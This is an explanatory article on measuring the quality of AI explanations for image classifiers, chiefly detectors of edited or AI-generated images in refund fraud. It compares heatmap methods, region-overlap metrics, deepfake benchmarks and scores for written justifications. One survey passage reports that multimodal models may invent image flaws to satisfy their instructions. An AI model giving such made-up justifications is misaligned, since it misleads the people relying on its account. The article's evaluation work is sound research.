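# Measuring the Quality of AI Explanations: Region Scores, Human Preference and Better Decisions

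## What an explanation of a classifier is, and what could be measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "cat" and "dog", or "real" and "fake". Most classifiers today are neural networks with millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from reading those numbers why a network gave a particular output. Researchers in explainable AI therefore build methods to explain individual outputs. An explanation may be a written justification or a heatmap, which is an image overlay that scores how much each part of the picture contributed to the output. Explanations are hard to judge because people want several different things from them, and each needs its own measurement.

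Suppose a customer of an online marketplace wants a refund for a ceramic mug and sends a photograph in which a crack runs down from the rim. A moderator must decide whether the customer edited the photograph. She has a detector, a classifier trained to tell edited or AI-generated images from untouched ones. It returns the label "fake" with a score of 0.93, a heatmap that is red over the crack, and one sentence: "The crack stops abruptly at the handle and casts no shadow."

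The mug is invented, but sellers do face such claims. The OECD's *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes fake photographs of damaged goods on Vinted, Amazon and Fnac. In China, 仝 (2026), in *用AI修图造假，问商户退款索赔？*, reported that a man in Hunan received a year in prison after more than a hundred orders and refund claims with AI pictures of rotten fruit. The same article describes a seller of woollen chew sticks for pets who spotted a fake because the broken end looked stiff and lacked the fluffy fibre of real wool. The seller gave a region-level justification, identifying a specific part of the image and what was wrong there.

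### Why accuracy is silent about reasons

The 0.93 is the network's confidence in the label "fake", on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers train such a network by running it on many labelled images and adjusting its internal numbers until its scores fit the labels. They then measure accuracy by counting how often the top label is correct on images they held back. Accuracy doesn't measure why the network gives a label, so two detectors can be equally accurate and depend on quite different evidence.

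Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of the held-out posts right. Its explanations showed weight on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. After the researchers removed many such words and retrained it, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the held-out posts but rose to 69.0% on the web pages. Choosing between the two versions by held-out accuracy would therefore have favored the one that did worse on the web pages.

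Detectors of fake images have the same weakness. According to *From Black Boxes to Glass Boxes* (2025), a survey of deepfake forensics, many reach high accuracy by learning the traces of particular generators or datasets, and their performance can drop sharply on new kinds of manipulation.

### How a heatmap comes about

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the general task as taking a trained model and an input with *d* features and returning *d* importance scores, one per feature. For a photograph, the features are pixels. The task has no unique solution, because a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 unknown scores and only one output to account for. Each method has to add its own definition of what "counted towards the output" means, so two methods can produce different heatmaps for the same classification, with no ground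 truth to show which one to trust.

Gradient methods ask how the score would move if something in the network changed very slightly. The best known is Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. It works on convolutional networks, which pass a picture through layers of small filters; each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records where in the picture its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the last such layer and computes the derivative of the class score *y* with respect to every cell of every feature map *A<sup>k</sup>*. The average derivative over the *Z* cells of a map becomes that map's weight. The method then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero (the ReLU operation), so that only evidence in favour of the class remains:

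$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The result is a coarse grid, which software then stretches over the picture. In the original paper's networks, the grid had 14 by 14 cells. On a 224-pixel image, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, which is far wider than a hairline crack.

Perturbation methods leave the inside of the network alone, damage the picture and record what happens to the score. The plainest is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and noted the probability of the correct label at each position; when the square hid a Pomeranian's face but not its ball, the top label became "tennis ball". LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, first cuts the picture into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring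 pixels. It greys out random subsets of them, collects the classifier's score for each damaged copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, in which copies close to the original count for more. The patches with the largest positive weights are the explanation. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used random masks instead: coarse grids of on and off cells, stretched to the size of the picture with soft edges and shifted by a random number of pixels. The importance of a pixel λ is roughly the average score over the masks that leave it visible,

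$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

where *f* is the classifier's score, *I* the picture, *M<sub>i</sub>* one of *N* masks, and 𝔼[*M*] the average visibility of a pixel.

The choice between the two families is partly practical. Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internals and takes little more computation than one pass through it. RISE only requires submitting pictures to the network and reading the scores, but it needs a great many pictures. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still uses both methods, and ran RISE with 4,000 masks. A marketplace that rents its detector from another company and sees only the scores could run RISE but not Grad-CAM.

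### How a written justification comes about

A heatmap marks a location in an image but doesn't identify a defect. If it highlights a crack in red, the reason could be a missing shadow, a wrong texture, or a detector that reacts to cracks in general. A written explanation can distinguish between these reasons.

Such sentences now typically come from a multimodal language model, which accepts pictures as well as text. An encoder turns the photograph into a sequence of vectors, which the model receives along with an instruction, such as to explain whether the image is authentic. The model then produces its answer one word fragment at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the picture, the instruction and the words so far. Developers can train it further on written examples describing errors in edited images.

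In some systems one model produces both the verdict and the justification. In others a separate detector supplies the 0.93, and the language model receives the photograph and the verdict and writes a reason. In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues called a justification "third-person" when an additional model produces it after learning from reasons that humans wrote or maps that humans drew, and "first-person" when it presents evidence about the classifier's own decision process. They held that third-person justifications are not high-fidelity. Even when a single model does both jobs, word-by-word generation does not guarantee that its justification describes the computation that led to its verdict.

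### Local edits and fully generated images

Image forensics is convenient for studying explanations because researchers can make the fakes themselves. If a researcher uses an editing tool to paint a crack onto a photograph of an intact mug, she can keep an edit mask, a pixel map of the area that the tool changed or that she asked it to change. She can then check a heatmap against this known region. The moderator can't do this because she has only the customer's upload.

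*From Black Boxes to Glass Boxes* describes how tiny manufacturing differences between the pixels of a camera sensor leave a stable noise pattern in every picture the camera takes. An altered patch often breaks or lacks that pattern while the rest of the photograph keeps it, so the evidence of a local edit sits in one place. A fully generated image never passed through a camera, so the pattern is missing everywhere, and a detector has to establish that it is absent instead of finding an inconsistency. This is harder because compression and resizing also weaken the pattern. A lawyer interviewed in 肖 (2026), *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, pointed out that marketplace platforms often compress uploads and that the original information may not survive.

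If the customer generated the whole scene, including the mug, the table and the crack, an edit mask would cover every pixel, and any heatmap would fall inside it. Heatmaps also have trouble showing evidence that is spread across a whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The presence or absence of superpixels can't explain that label, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. A faint statistical trace that a generator leaves across an entire image is hard to show for the same reason.

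People can still mark visible errors in a fully generated picture. In 仝's article, for example, a beef seller noticed garbled Chinese characters in a customer's photograph of mouldy meat. But a mark around those characters would record what one person noticed, and another person might mark something else.

### Four questions about one explanation

The moderator, or a researcher studying her, can put four questions to the red patch and the sentence about the shadow.

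- Is it true of the image? It is if the customer altered the pixels under the red patch, and if the crack does stop at the handle and cast no shadow.
- Is it true of the model? This is faithfulness: how well the explanation reflects what the detector relied on for its 0.93.
- Does it convince people? This is plausibility, and an explanation can have it without being faithful or correct.
- Does it improve their decisions? It does if the moderator grants and refuses refunds correctly more often than she would with the score alone.

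With small changes to the case, the answers no longer agree. Suppose the customer did paint the crack on, but every fake in the detector's training data was a PNG file and every genuine photograph a JPEG. The 0.93 then rests on the file format, a shortcut that predicts the label in the data but is not a trace of editing. The sentence, which a separate language model wrote, is true of the photograph but false of the detector. The moderator is right to refuse the refund, but she has no warning that the detector will also flag the next honest customer who uploads a PNG. A heatmap could mislead her in the same way. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that guided backpropagation, an earlier gradient method, drew nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog" on a photograph of both animals. A method that mostly traces fine detail could highlight a crack whatever the detector had computed.

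Now suppose the crack is real and the heatmap highlights a corner of the table. If the detector did react to the table, the heatmap is faithful. It doesn't point to an edit, and the moderator will find it odd, but this helps her because it gives her grounds to doubt the score. Petsiuk and colleagues made the same point with a classifier that labels a picture "car" because of the road. A heatmap that highlights the road is right about the classifier, but a comparison with a box around the car counts it as wrong.

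Ribeiro and colleagues found that odd explanations helped people recognize a bad classifier. They deliberately trained the classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it then called any animal in snow a wolf. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it. After the students also saw explanations that highlighted the snow, 3 did. The group was small and had taken machine learning courses, so the result is weak evidence of how a busy moderator would react.

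A convincing explanation can also make a decision worse. If the crack is real but the detector wrongly flags it, a fluent explanation about suspiciously sharp edges may lead a moderator who had doubted the score to reject an honest claim. Researchers call it over-reliance when people follow AI advice that is wrong. An explanation can also convince someone without changing the outcome. 肖 describes a clothing seller, Li Ran, who had agreed to a refund if the buyer cut up the garment. The buyer's photograph showed a neat zigzag edge, and the garment's bow and pattern were missing. An AI tool indicated that the picture might be a composite. Li listed the flaws, and the buyer dropped the claim but filed it again the next day. Li refused, and the platform paid the buyer anyway.

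### Tests with and without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations differently, by whether people take part and how close their task is to the real one.

Application-grounded evaluation uses real users and real tasks. In the mug example, moderators would decide refund claims with and without the explanation, and the researcher would count correct decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation from another human would have helped. They also allow experts to do a shorter or partial version of the task, since moderators' time is expensive.

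Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. A researcher can ask them which of two explanations is better. She can also give them an explanation and an input and ask them to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct, or ask what would have to change in the photograph for the detector to return "real".

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a computed proxy for quality, such as the share of a heatmap that falls inside the edit mask, or the drop in the classifier's score after software deletes the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered such proxies most appropriate when experiments with people had validated the kind of model under test, when a method was still immature, or when human experiments would be unethical.

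Tests in the same category of this division can address different ones of the four questions. The share inside the edit mask and the drop after deletion are both measured without people, but the first concerns the image and the second concerns the model. Among the simplified tasks, choosing between two explanations measures plausibility, while predicting the detector's output tests whether a person has understood the detector. Only the application-grounded test measures decisions directly, and an explanation that is false of the model can still do well on it, as with the PNG files.

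The two papers also disagree about whether people should be part of the evaluation. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to leave them out, arguing that a comparison with human judgement cannot reveal what caused a classifier's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as the ability to explain "in understandable terms to a human" and called human evaluation essential. Each position is reasonable for its own question, because the moderator is needed to test whether an explanation is useful but not whether it is faithful to the classifier.

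Evidence that an easily obtained score predicts one that is harder to obtain would connect the two. Doshi-Velez and Kim put this first among their open problems, asking which proxies are best for which real-world applications. They imagined a large table with tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in each cell, but conceded that filling it would be costly because every cell needs an experiment in a real application. They also guessed that content moderation might have more in common with preventing medical errors at the bedside than with scientific data analysis, since both require a quick decision about a single case.

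## The view that a good explanation marks the right region

The simplest proxy to compute for a heatmap is its overlap with a region of interest (ROI), a part of the picture that someone has marked as containing the evidence. In the mug example, the region is the painted crack, and a heatmap scores well if it is red there and pale elsewhere. These overlap scores, called ROI statistics, come from research on object recognition, where the heatmap for "dog" should cover the dog. Researchers still use them widely, according to *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for object detectors.

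Image forensics suits this approach well. The researcher fixes the target before any heatmap exists, so she can't adjust it to favour a map she has seen. Once the masks are made, a computer can score thousands of maps, and another laboratory that repeats the calculation will get the same numbers. Baldassarre, Debard and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Metrics for Evaluating Explanations of Video DeepFake Detectors*, wanted a repeatable benchmark because they considered user studies hard to reproduce, though they did not propose to replace human judgement. A reviewer can also check a marked place. If the moderator refuses a refund because of the crack, her supervisor can look at the crack in the photograph.

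When someone edits a fifth of a photograph, the correct label changes from "real" to "fake" only because of that fifth. Baldassarre and colleagues conceded that people and computers may look elsewhere for evidence, for instance by comparing a smiling mouth with frowning eyes. But they argued that someone who asks why a video is fake expects to see the manipulation, not the natural-looking features around it. They therefore treated the mask as the correct explanation.

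They attached two conditions: the detector must be well trained and the heatmap method faithful. A low score may mean that the detector is poorly trained, the heatmap method is unfaithful, the region itself is wrong, or the detector uses evidence outside the region. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) describes the last case as arguably the most insightful.

### Four ways to score the overlap

Let *h<sub>i</sub>* be the non-negative relevance that a heatmap gives to pixel *i*, and let *R* be the set of pixels in the region.

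The pointing game uses only the peak of the map. In the version that *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced, a heatmap scores a hit if its most relevant pixel lies on the object or within 15 pixels of it. For each kind of object, the accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}$$

and the final score is the average over all kinds. One well-placed pixel is enough, wherever the rest of the relevance lies. The game needs no threshold, so it can compare methods whose maps look very different. It is also easy to win when the object is large or central. On VOC07, a set of everyday photographs, always choosing the centre of the picture scored 69.5%, and the best heatmap method scored 85.1%. On COCO, where many scenes are more crowded, the figures were 27.7% and 53.8%.

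*Score-CAM* (2019) replaced the peak with the whole map. Its "energy-based pointing game" measures relevance mass, the share of all relevance that falls inside the region:

$$\mathrm{Mass} = \frac{\sum_{i\in R} h_i}{\sum_{i} h_i}$$

If a map gives every pixel the same relevance, its mass equals the region's share of the image. A mass of 45% is therefore good for a region that covers a fifth of the image but poor for one that covers half. A map can also have a high mass without covering the whole region, because all its relevance could sit in one corner.

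Intersection over union (IoU) does require coverage. Software first turns the heatmap into a yes-or-no map *B*, which contains every pixel with relevance above a threshold θ. It then divides the area that *B* and *R* share by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|B\cap R|}{|B\cup R|}$$

A heatmap scores 1 only if the marked pixels match the region exactly. It scores lower if it marks pixels outside the region or misses pixels inside it. This is a demanding standard for an explanation, since a detector may recognise the edit from only one end of a crack.

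The result depends on the threshold θ. Several studies of object localisation fixed it at 0.2, according to *MinMaxCAM* (2021), although the ideal value varies with the dataset, the network and the heatmap method. A fixed threshold can therefore disadvantage a method merely because its heatmap values are spread differently.

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) proposed two remedies. In the one for data that contain only boxes, the researcher draws a tight box around the marked pixels, counts a success if its IoU with the true box is high enough, and reports the accuracy at the best threshold for marking pixels. The first version required an IoU of 0.5; a revised version averages the results for 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Using the best threshold removes an arbitrary choice from the comparison, but finding it requires the true boxes, which a moderator with a new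 upload doesn't have.

Where the data contain masks, the remedy is pixel average precision (PxAP). At each threshold τ, precision is the share of marked pixels that lie in the region, and recall is the share of the region that the marked pixels cover. Lowering the threshold step by step from strict to lenient gives

$$\mathrm{PxAP} = \sum_{l} \mathrm{Prec}(\tau_l)\,\big(\mathrm{Rec}(\tau_l)-\mathrm{Rec}(\tau_{l-1})\big)$$

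which is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A heatmap scores well if it ranks pixels inside the region above pixels outside it. The journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), also averages the result over classes so that each counts equally.

Cosmetic changes to a heatmap affect some of the four scores but not others. If a developer squares every value to make the map look crisper, the peak and the ranking of the pixels stay the same, so the pointing game result and the PxAP for that picture don't change. Relevance mass and IoU at a fixed threshold do change, although the map contains no new information about the detector.

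### One heatmap, three verdicts

Suppose software divides the photograph of the mug into a grid of 100 cells, and the edit covers 20 of them. The heatmap puts 45% of its relevance inside the edit. A uniform map, which carries no information, would put 20% there, so the heatmap's relevance mass is more than twice as high.

At a medium threshold, the heatmap marks 25 cells, 12 of them inside the 20-cell edit. Together the two areas cover 20 + 25 − 12 = 33 cells, so the IoU is 12/33 = 0.36. That would be enough if the required IoU were 0.3, but not if it were 0.5. The single most relevant cell is on the mug's handle, outside the edit, so it counts as a miss in the pointing game.

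The same map at other thresholds might look like this:

| Threshold | Cells marked | In the edit | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 7 | 7/23 = 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Middling | 25 | 12 | 12/33 = 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Lenient | 50 | 18 | 18/52 = 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| None | 100 | 20 | 20/100 = 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The middling and lenient thresholds give almost the same IoU, but a moderator would find the middling one far more useful because it marks a quarter of the picture instead of half. With these four thresholds, PxAP is 0.70 × 0.35 + 0.48 × 0.25 + 0.36 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.10, or about 0.49. A uniform map would get 0.20.

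Each of these scores is valid for a different use of the map. If the moderator only glances at the reddest spot, the miss is the result that matters, because she will look at the handle. If she studies the whole overlay, relevance mass is closer to what she sees. If she wants software to cut out the edited area for a report, she needs a high IoU. A researcher who publishes one of these scores makes an assumption, stated or not, about how people will use the map.

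### Regions that people draw

The same disagreement appears in real data. In *Saliency-Bench*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) aimed to standardise region scores, because earlier datasets came with different formats and metrics. They put eight image collections, ranging from 361 pancreas scans to 17,654 luggage X-rays, into one format, with a class label for every image and marked regions to check against. A shared program computes the average IoU, the pointing game and a separate test of faithfulness. They ran six heatmap methods on two convolutional networks, using the same training and test split throughout.

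With one of the networks, Grad-CAM had the lowest average IoU of the six methods on the luggage scans (0.12) but the highest pointing score (0.70). On photographs of men and women, Integrated Gradients, another gradient method, had the highest IoU (0.34) but the lowest pointing score (0.21). Zhang and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the two scores for each method on that network, and the coefficients ranged from 0.09 to 0.85. A common format makes results comparable between laboratories, but the ranking of methods still depends on which score is used.

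The regions in the benchmark also represent different things. For the photographs of people and of landscapes, five annotators drew around whatever they thought relevant to the label. For lung scans, up to four radiologists had marked each nodule, and the benchmark includes only those on which at least half agreed. For the luggage, the region is a box around the forbidden item. For 37 breeds of cats and dogs, it is the outline of the whole animal, used in place of a human explanation.

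Each kind of marked region can be wrong in a different way. The annotators' choices may introduce bias, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A box around a pair of scissors includes a lot of background, and relevance that falls there counts as correct. *Score-CAM* also used boxes, and acknowledged that exact outlines should be more accurate. But if a dog's ears are enough to tell its breed, a heatmap that covers only the ears is a good explanation, even though it has a low IoU with an outline of the whole dog.

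Edited photographs pose a more basic difficulty because people often can't find the edit. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Masks to Pixels and Meaning*, showed ten participants 1,000 images, half of them altered with recent generative models, and asked them to draw boxes around anything that looked manipulated. The boxes reached an IoU of 10.7%. Some of that shortfall comes from comparing rectangles with irregular patches of changed pixels, but the boxes also missed more than four-fifths of those pixels. Forensic researchers therefore need a way to mark the region that doesn't depend on people seeing the edit.

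### Regions by construction: deepfake videos

In 2022, Baldassarre and colleagues found a way to make such regions for faces. They took a real video and its deepfake, used a separate program to locate the eyes, nose and mouth, and copied just one of these parts from the fake into the real video. If they copied the mouth, for example, every pixel outside it was original. The procedure works only if the two videos line up exactly in space and time, so they could use only 230 fakes from the DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) and 107 from Google's DeepFake Detection Dataset (DFD), two collections from 2019 and 2020.

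They called the ability to mark the swapped part "manipulation detection" and measured it with two scores that need no threshold. *M*<sub>in</sub> is the relevance mass inside the part. *P*<sub>100</sub> is the share of the 100 most relevant pixels that fall inside it, which allows for artefacts much smaller than a whole mouth.

Three further scores describe the look of a heatmap without any region. For a video with *n* pixels over all its frames, they are

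$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\rho}\lVert\nabla h(\rho)\rVert_1,\qquad \sigma=|\det\Sigma|,\qquad G=\frac{2}{n}\,\frac{\sum_i i\,h_{(i)}}{\sum_i h_{(i)}}-\frac{n+1}{n}$$

Smoothness is measured by total variation (TV), the average difference in relevance between a pixel and its neighbours in the same frame and the next. Low values mean a smooth map. Locality treats the heatmap as a cloud of points in space and time and computes the volume σ of its covariance matrix Σ, which is small when the relevance is concentrated in one place. Sparsity is the Gini index *G*, which economists use to measure wealth inequality. It is computed from the values *h*<sub>(*i*)</sub> sorted from lowest to highest, and approaches 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all the relevance. All three measure legibility, so a smooth, compact patch of relevance would score well even if it were on the wrong cheek.

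The team trained several detectors on about 19,000 real and 100,000 fake videos and explained them all with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. They had chosen SmoothGrad because deleting the pixels it ranked highest lowered the fake score the most. The table gives averages over three training runs, in per cent. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random fake video above a random real one, so random guessing gives 50.

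| Detector | AUROC, DFDC | *M*<sub>in</sub>, DFDC | *P*<sub>100</sub>, DFDC | *M*<sub>in</sub>, DFD | *P*<sub>100</sub>, DFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional baseline | 89.0 | 17.4 | 29.4 | 17.1 | 28.6 |
| Baseline with smoothness penalty | 87.4 | 17.7 | 34.5 | 17.2 | 30.1 |
| Vision transformer | 96.4 | 22.1 | 36.0 | 20.4 | 29.8 |
| Baseline on edge-preserving blur | 54.2 | 12.2 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 16.1 |

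The smoothness penalty, which discourages abrupt changes inside the network during training, made the heatmaps smoother, sparser and more local. On DFDC it also moved more of the top 100 pixels into the swapped part, but it hardly changed the overall share of relevance there. It also reduced accuracy somewhat. The transformer network was the best detector and had the highest *M*<sub>in</sub> on both datasets. It led in *P*<sub>100</sub> on DFDC but not on DFD, where the runs differed from one another by more than the gap to the baseline. Training on videos with a milder blur lowered accuracy without consistently improving the heatmaps, and the team advised against it.

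Even in the best detector's maps, almost four-fifths of the relevance falls outside the part that made the video fake. Training failed for the detector in the last row of the table, and Baldassarre and colleagues left it out of their discussion of explanations. Its heatmaps still had 12.2% of their relevance inside the swapped part, compared with 17.4% for a detector that worked. Eyes, noses and mouths take up a good part of a cropped face, and their strong edges probably account for some of that share. *P*<sub>100</sub> separates the two detectors more clearly, at 13.5% for the failed one and 29.4% for the working one.

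Baldassarre and colleagues point out that neither region score can distinguish a heatmap concentrated on the visible artefact from one spread evenly inside the mask. They did not test whether people prefer maps with higher scores. Their user study, with 34 participants, compared four ways of displaying a heatmap, and the favourite was the one that coloured whole facial features. A high score also does not establish that a moderator will decide more accurately.

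### Regions from edit masks and pixel differences

Copying a mouth from one video into another gives an exact edited region, but current editing tools rarely give one. *Less Supervision, Better Generalization* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) sorts these tools into three groups. Some open models, such as Stable Diffusion's inpainting version, take a mask as input, so a researcher can keep the mask. Consumer tools such as Adobe Firefly let the user brush over an area, but the selection may be lost once someone shares the picture. Models such as Gemini's image editor follow a written instruction and need no mask. *LocateEdit-Bench* (2026) calls this instruction-based editing the de facto standard.

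Even if the researcher has kept the mask, it shows where the tool was asked to edit, which may differ from where it changed pixels. A diffusion model compresses the whole picture into a compact code, alters the code and decodes it, so pixels far from the requested edit can change slightly. Shang and colleagues found untouched pixels inside masks and altered pixels outside them. A heatmap then loses points for correctly marking an altered pixel outside the mask.

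Lee and colleagues argue that training on such masks also harms detectors, because the masks label generator traces outside the marked region as real. They trained two versions of one network to locate fake regions, one with masks and one with only the labels "real" and "fake". On images from the generator used in training, the version with masks had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 92%, compared with 36% for the other. On images from Flux.1, a newer generator, the version with masks scored 3% and the other 29%. The two versions also had different output layers, so masks may not be the whole cause. Lee and colleagues still used masks to calculate these scores, because they had nothing better to measure against.

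*Seeing the Edit* (2026) compared 1,653 edited images with their originals, pixel by pixel, to measure how much the masks missed. The masks covered 20.9% of the pixels on average. Only 2.3% of all pixels had visibly changed and lay outside the masks, so the masks were nearly complete for visible changes. The test counted a pixel as changed only if its colour had shifted noticeably after slight blurring, so it would miss the faint traces that concern Lee and colleagues. Two detectors that the researchers had trained further on such edits flagged 17.0% and 13.9% of the unchanged pixels far from the mask. The original release of one of these detectors had flagged 7.4%. *Seeing the Edit* says this result would be expected if the detectors had learned a trace that runs through the whole image.

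If the original photograph is available, a researcher can do without the tool's mask and derive the region from the pictures themselves. Shang and colleagues subtract the edited image *I*<sub>gen</sub> from the original *I*<sub>orig</sub> and keep every pixel where the difference exceeds a threshold τ:

$$M_\tau(x,y)=\mathbb{1}\big(\,|I_{\mathrm{orig}}(x,y)-I_{\mathrm{gen}}(x,y)|>\tau\,\big)$$

This brings back the threshold problem, this time in the ground truth. A low threshold includes faint changes that no person would notice, and a high one keeps only the most visible part of the edit. Raising τ from 0.05 to 0.1 in both training and testing lowered the IoU of the paper's own detector from 18.1% to 12.0%.

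Comparing two pictures can also mark the wrong regions when they don't line up. *PromptForge-350k* (2026) reports that some editing models crop the image slightly, which shifts everything in it, so its pipeline aligns each pair first. It then compares features from a vision network instead of raw colours, to ignore small variations in unedited areas. Lee and colleagues asked three editors to replace a red bus with a yellow taxi, and found differences in shadows, reflections and background well beyond the vehicle. When they asked for the scene to be changed to daytime, there was no single edited region to find.

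The reverse error occurs when an edit barely changes the colours. Shang and colleagues describe a model that replaced a black oven with a similar one. Subtracting one image from the other leaves almost nothing, although the whole oven is fake. They discard a sample if the changed pixels overlap too little with the input mask, which makes the labels more accurate but also removes some of the most deceptive edits from the test.

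Some findings hold even when the reference regions change. *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (2026) reports that programs for locating edits do worse on plausible edits than on ones that look odd. The researchers rescored nine programs on three image collections, replacing the original masks with regions from pixel differences, and the programs still did worse on plausible edits in 26 of 27 comparisons. This supports the finding that plausible edits are harder to locate, but it doesn't show that any single IoU value is trustworthy.

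An original photograph can also serve as a control. Editors tend to change conspicuous objects, and a heatmap may highlight such an object whether or not anyone has edited it. *Frozen DINO Localizes Image Edits Without a Localizer* (2026) therefore runs its method on the unedited picture too, scores the result with the same mask, and subtracts that score from the edited picture's score. In the grid example, if the heatmap for the intact mug already had 40% of its relevance in those 20 cells, the edit would account for only 5 of the 45 points.

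## Checking written justifications region by region

A researcher can lay a heatmap over an edit mask and count pixels, but she can't do that with a sentence. To hold a written justification to the same standard, she has to check that it names what the edit changed, states a defect that a reader can see there, and claims nothing that the image doesn't show. The last requirement is harder to meet in words than in a heatmap, because a heatmap can only be wrong about the location, while a sentence can also describe a defect that doesn't exist in the right location.

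The survey *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) describes multimodal language models' explanations of ambiguous textures and subtle colour shifts as often empty or far-fetched, and warns that the models may invent flaws to satisfy their instructions. *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026) measured how well five models identified the kinds of defect in fake images, using F1 scores, where 100 is perfect. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) scored 91.7 on defective symbols, where random guessing scored 30.6. On textures it scored 9.3, well below the 29.9 for guessing. On violations of physics, the best of the five models scored 17.1, against 12.0 for guessing.

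### Specific sentences and true sentences

"The lighting looks off" would fit almost any photograph. To separate such remarks from useful ones, Kundu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *FORGE*, a system that detects and explains deepfakes, had people rate the specificity of explanations from 1 to 5. Applied to the photograph of the cracked mug, the scale works like this:

| Score | What the explanation names | Example |
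|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing in particular | "The photograph looks edited." |
| 2 | A vague area, without a defect | "The lighting looks off." |
| 3 | A region, without a defect | "The crack looks fake." |
| 4 | A region and a defect | "The crack casts no shadow." |
| 5 | A precise part and a defect located there | "The lower end of the crack stops dead at the handle." |

The moderator can check the last sentence in a few seconds. But the sentence would score 5 even if it were wrong and the crack continued across the handle, because the scale measures only precision. Kundu and colleagues therefore had the raters score separately whether every defect named was visible in the image. They call this "faithfulness", although it measures whether the explanation matches the image, not whether it matches what the detector relied on. The raters also judged, on a third scale, how much the explanation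 would help an investigator decide where to look next.

After 90 minutes of training from a forensics expert, three graduate students from outside the project rated explanations of 300 images without knowing which system had written them. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.74 for truth to the image, 0.71 for specificity and 0.68 for helpfulness. On manipulated faces, FORGE averaged 4.31 for truth and 4.18 for specificity, while PaliGemma2, a general model without forensic training, averaged 1.82 and 1.54. The two ratings were closely correlated across the six systems tested, although a system could in principle become more specific by inventing details.

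### EntityScore and EvidenceScore

Human ratings are too slow for a large benchmark. For *XPlainVerse*, Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026) assembled a million real and manipulated images and devised two scores that software can compute for any explanation of a fake. Both scores compare the explanation with a reference explanation of the same image. Multimodal models wrote most of the references, given the original photograph and the editing instruction. Twelve people wrote references for 2,000 of the images.

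First, a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, reads the two texts separately and extracts two lists from each. One list contains the entities, which are the objects or regions the text uses as evidence, so a passing mention of "the scene" doesn't count. The other list contains the claims, which are checkable observations about those entities, such as "the crack casts no shadow".

The same model then checks the lists in both directions. It goes through the items from the new explanation and decides whether the reference text supports each one. The share that it supports is the precision *P*. It then goes through the items from the reference and decides whether the new explanation contains each one, which gives the recall *R*. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two:

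$$\mathrm{Score}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The calculation for entities gives EntityScore, and the same calculation for claims gives EvidenceScore.

Suppose the reference for the mug is: "The crack casts no shadow and its edges are too sharp. The glaze beside it is smeared." The reference has two entities (crack and glaze) and three claims. A detector outputs: "The crack casts no shadow, and the grain of the tabletop repeats." This has two entities (crack and tabletop) and two claims.

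| | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 1/2 | 1/2 | EntityScore = 0.50 |
| Claims | 1/2 | 1/3 | EvidenceScore = 0.40 |

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a detector can't score well by listing everything in the picture. If it named ten objects, including the crack and the glaze, its entity recall would be 1 but its precision would be only 0.2. The ordinary average of those two values is 0.60, while their harmonic mean is 0.33.

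Narang and colleagues also set rules for difficult cases. Different names for the same region count as a match, but a name too broad to locate the defect doesn't. An explanation that names the right object but the wrong defect earns credit for the entity only. These rules still leave room for judgement. In the paper's example, according to the reference, the letters of a "CITY PARK" sign look flat, fit poorly with their metal supports, and have bars passing through them. The new explanation describes the letters as floating, with bars going through them. It receives full marks on both scores, although it never mentions flatness.

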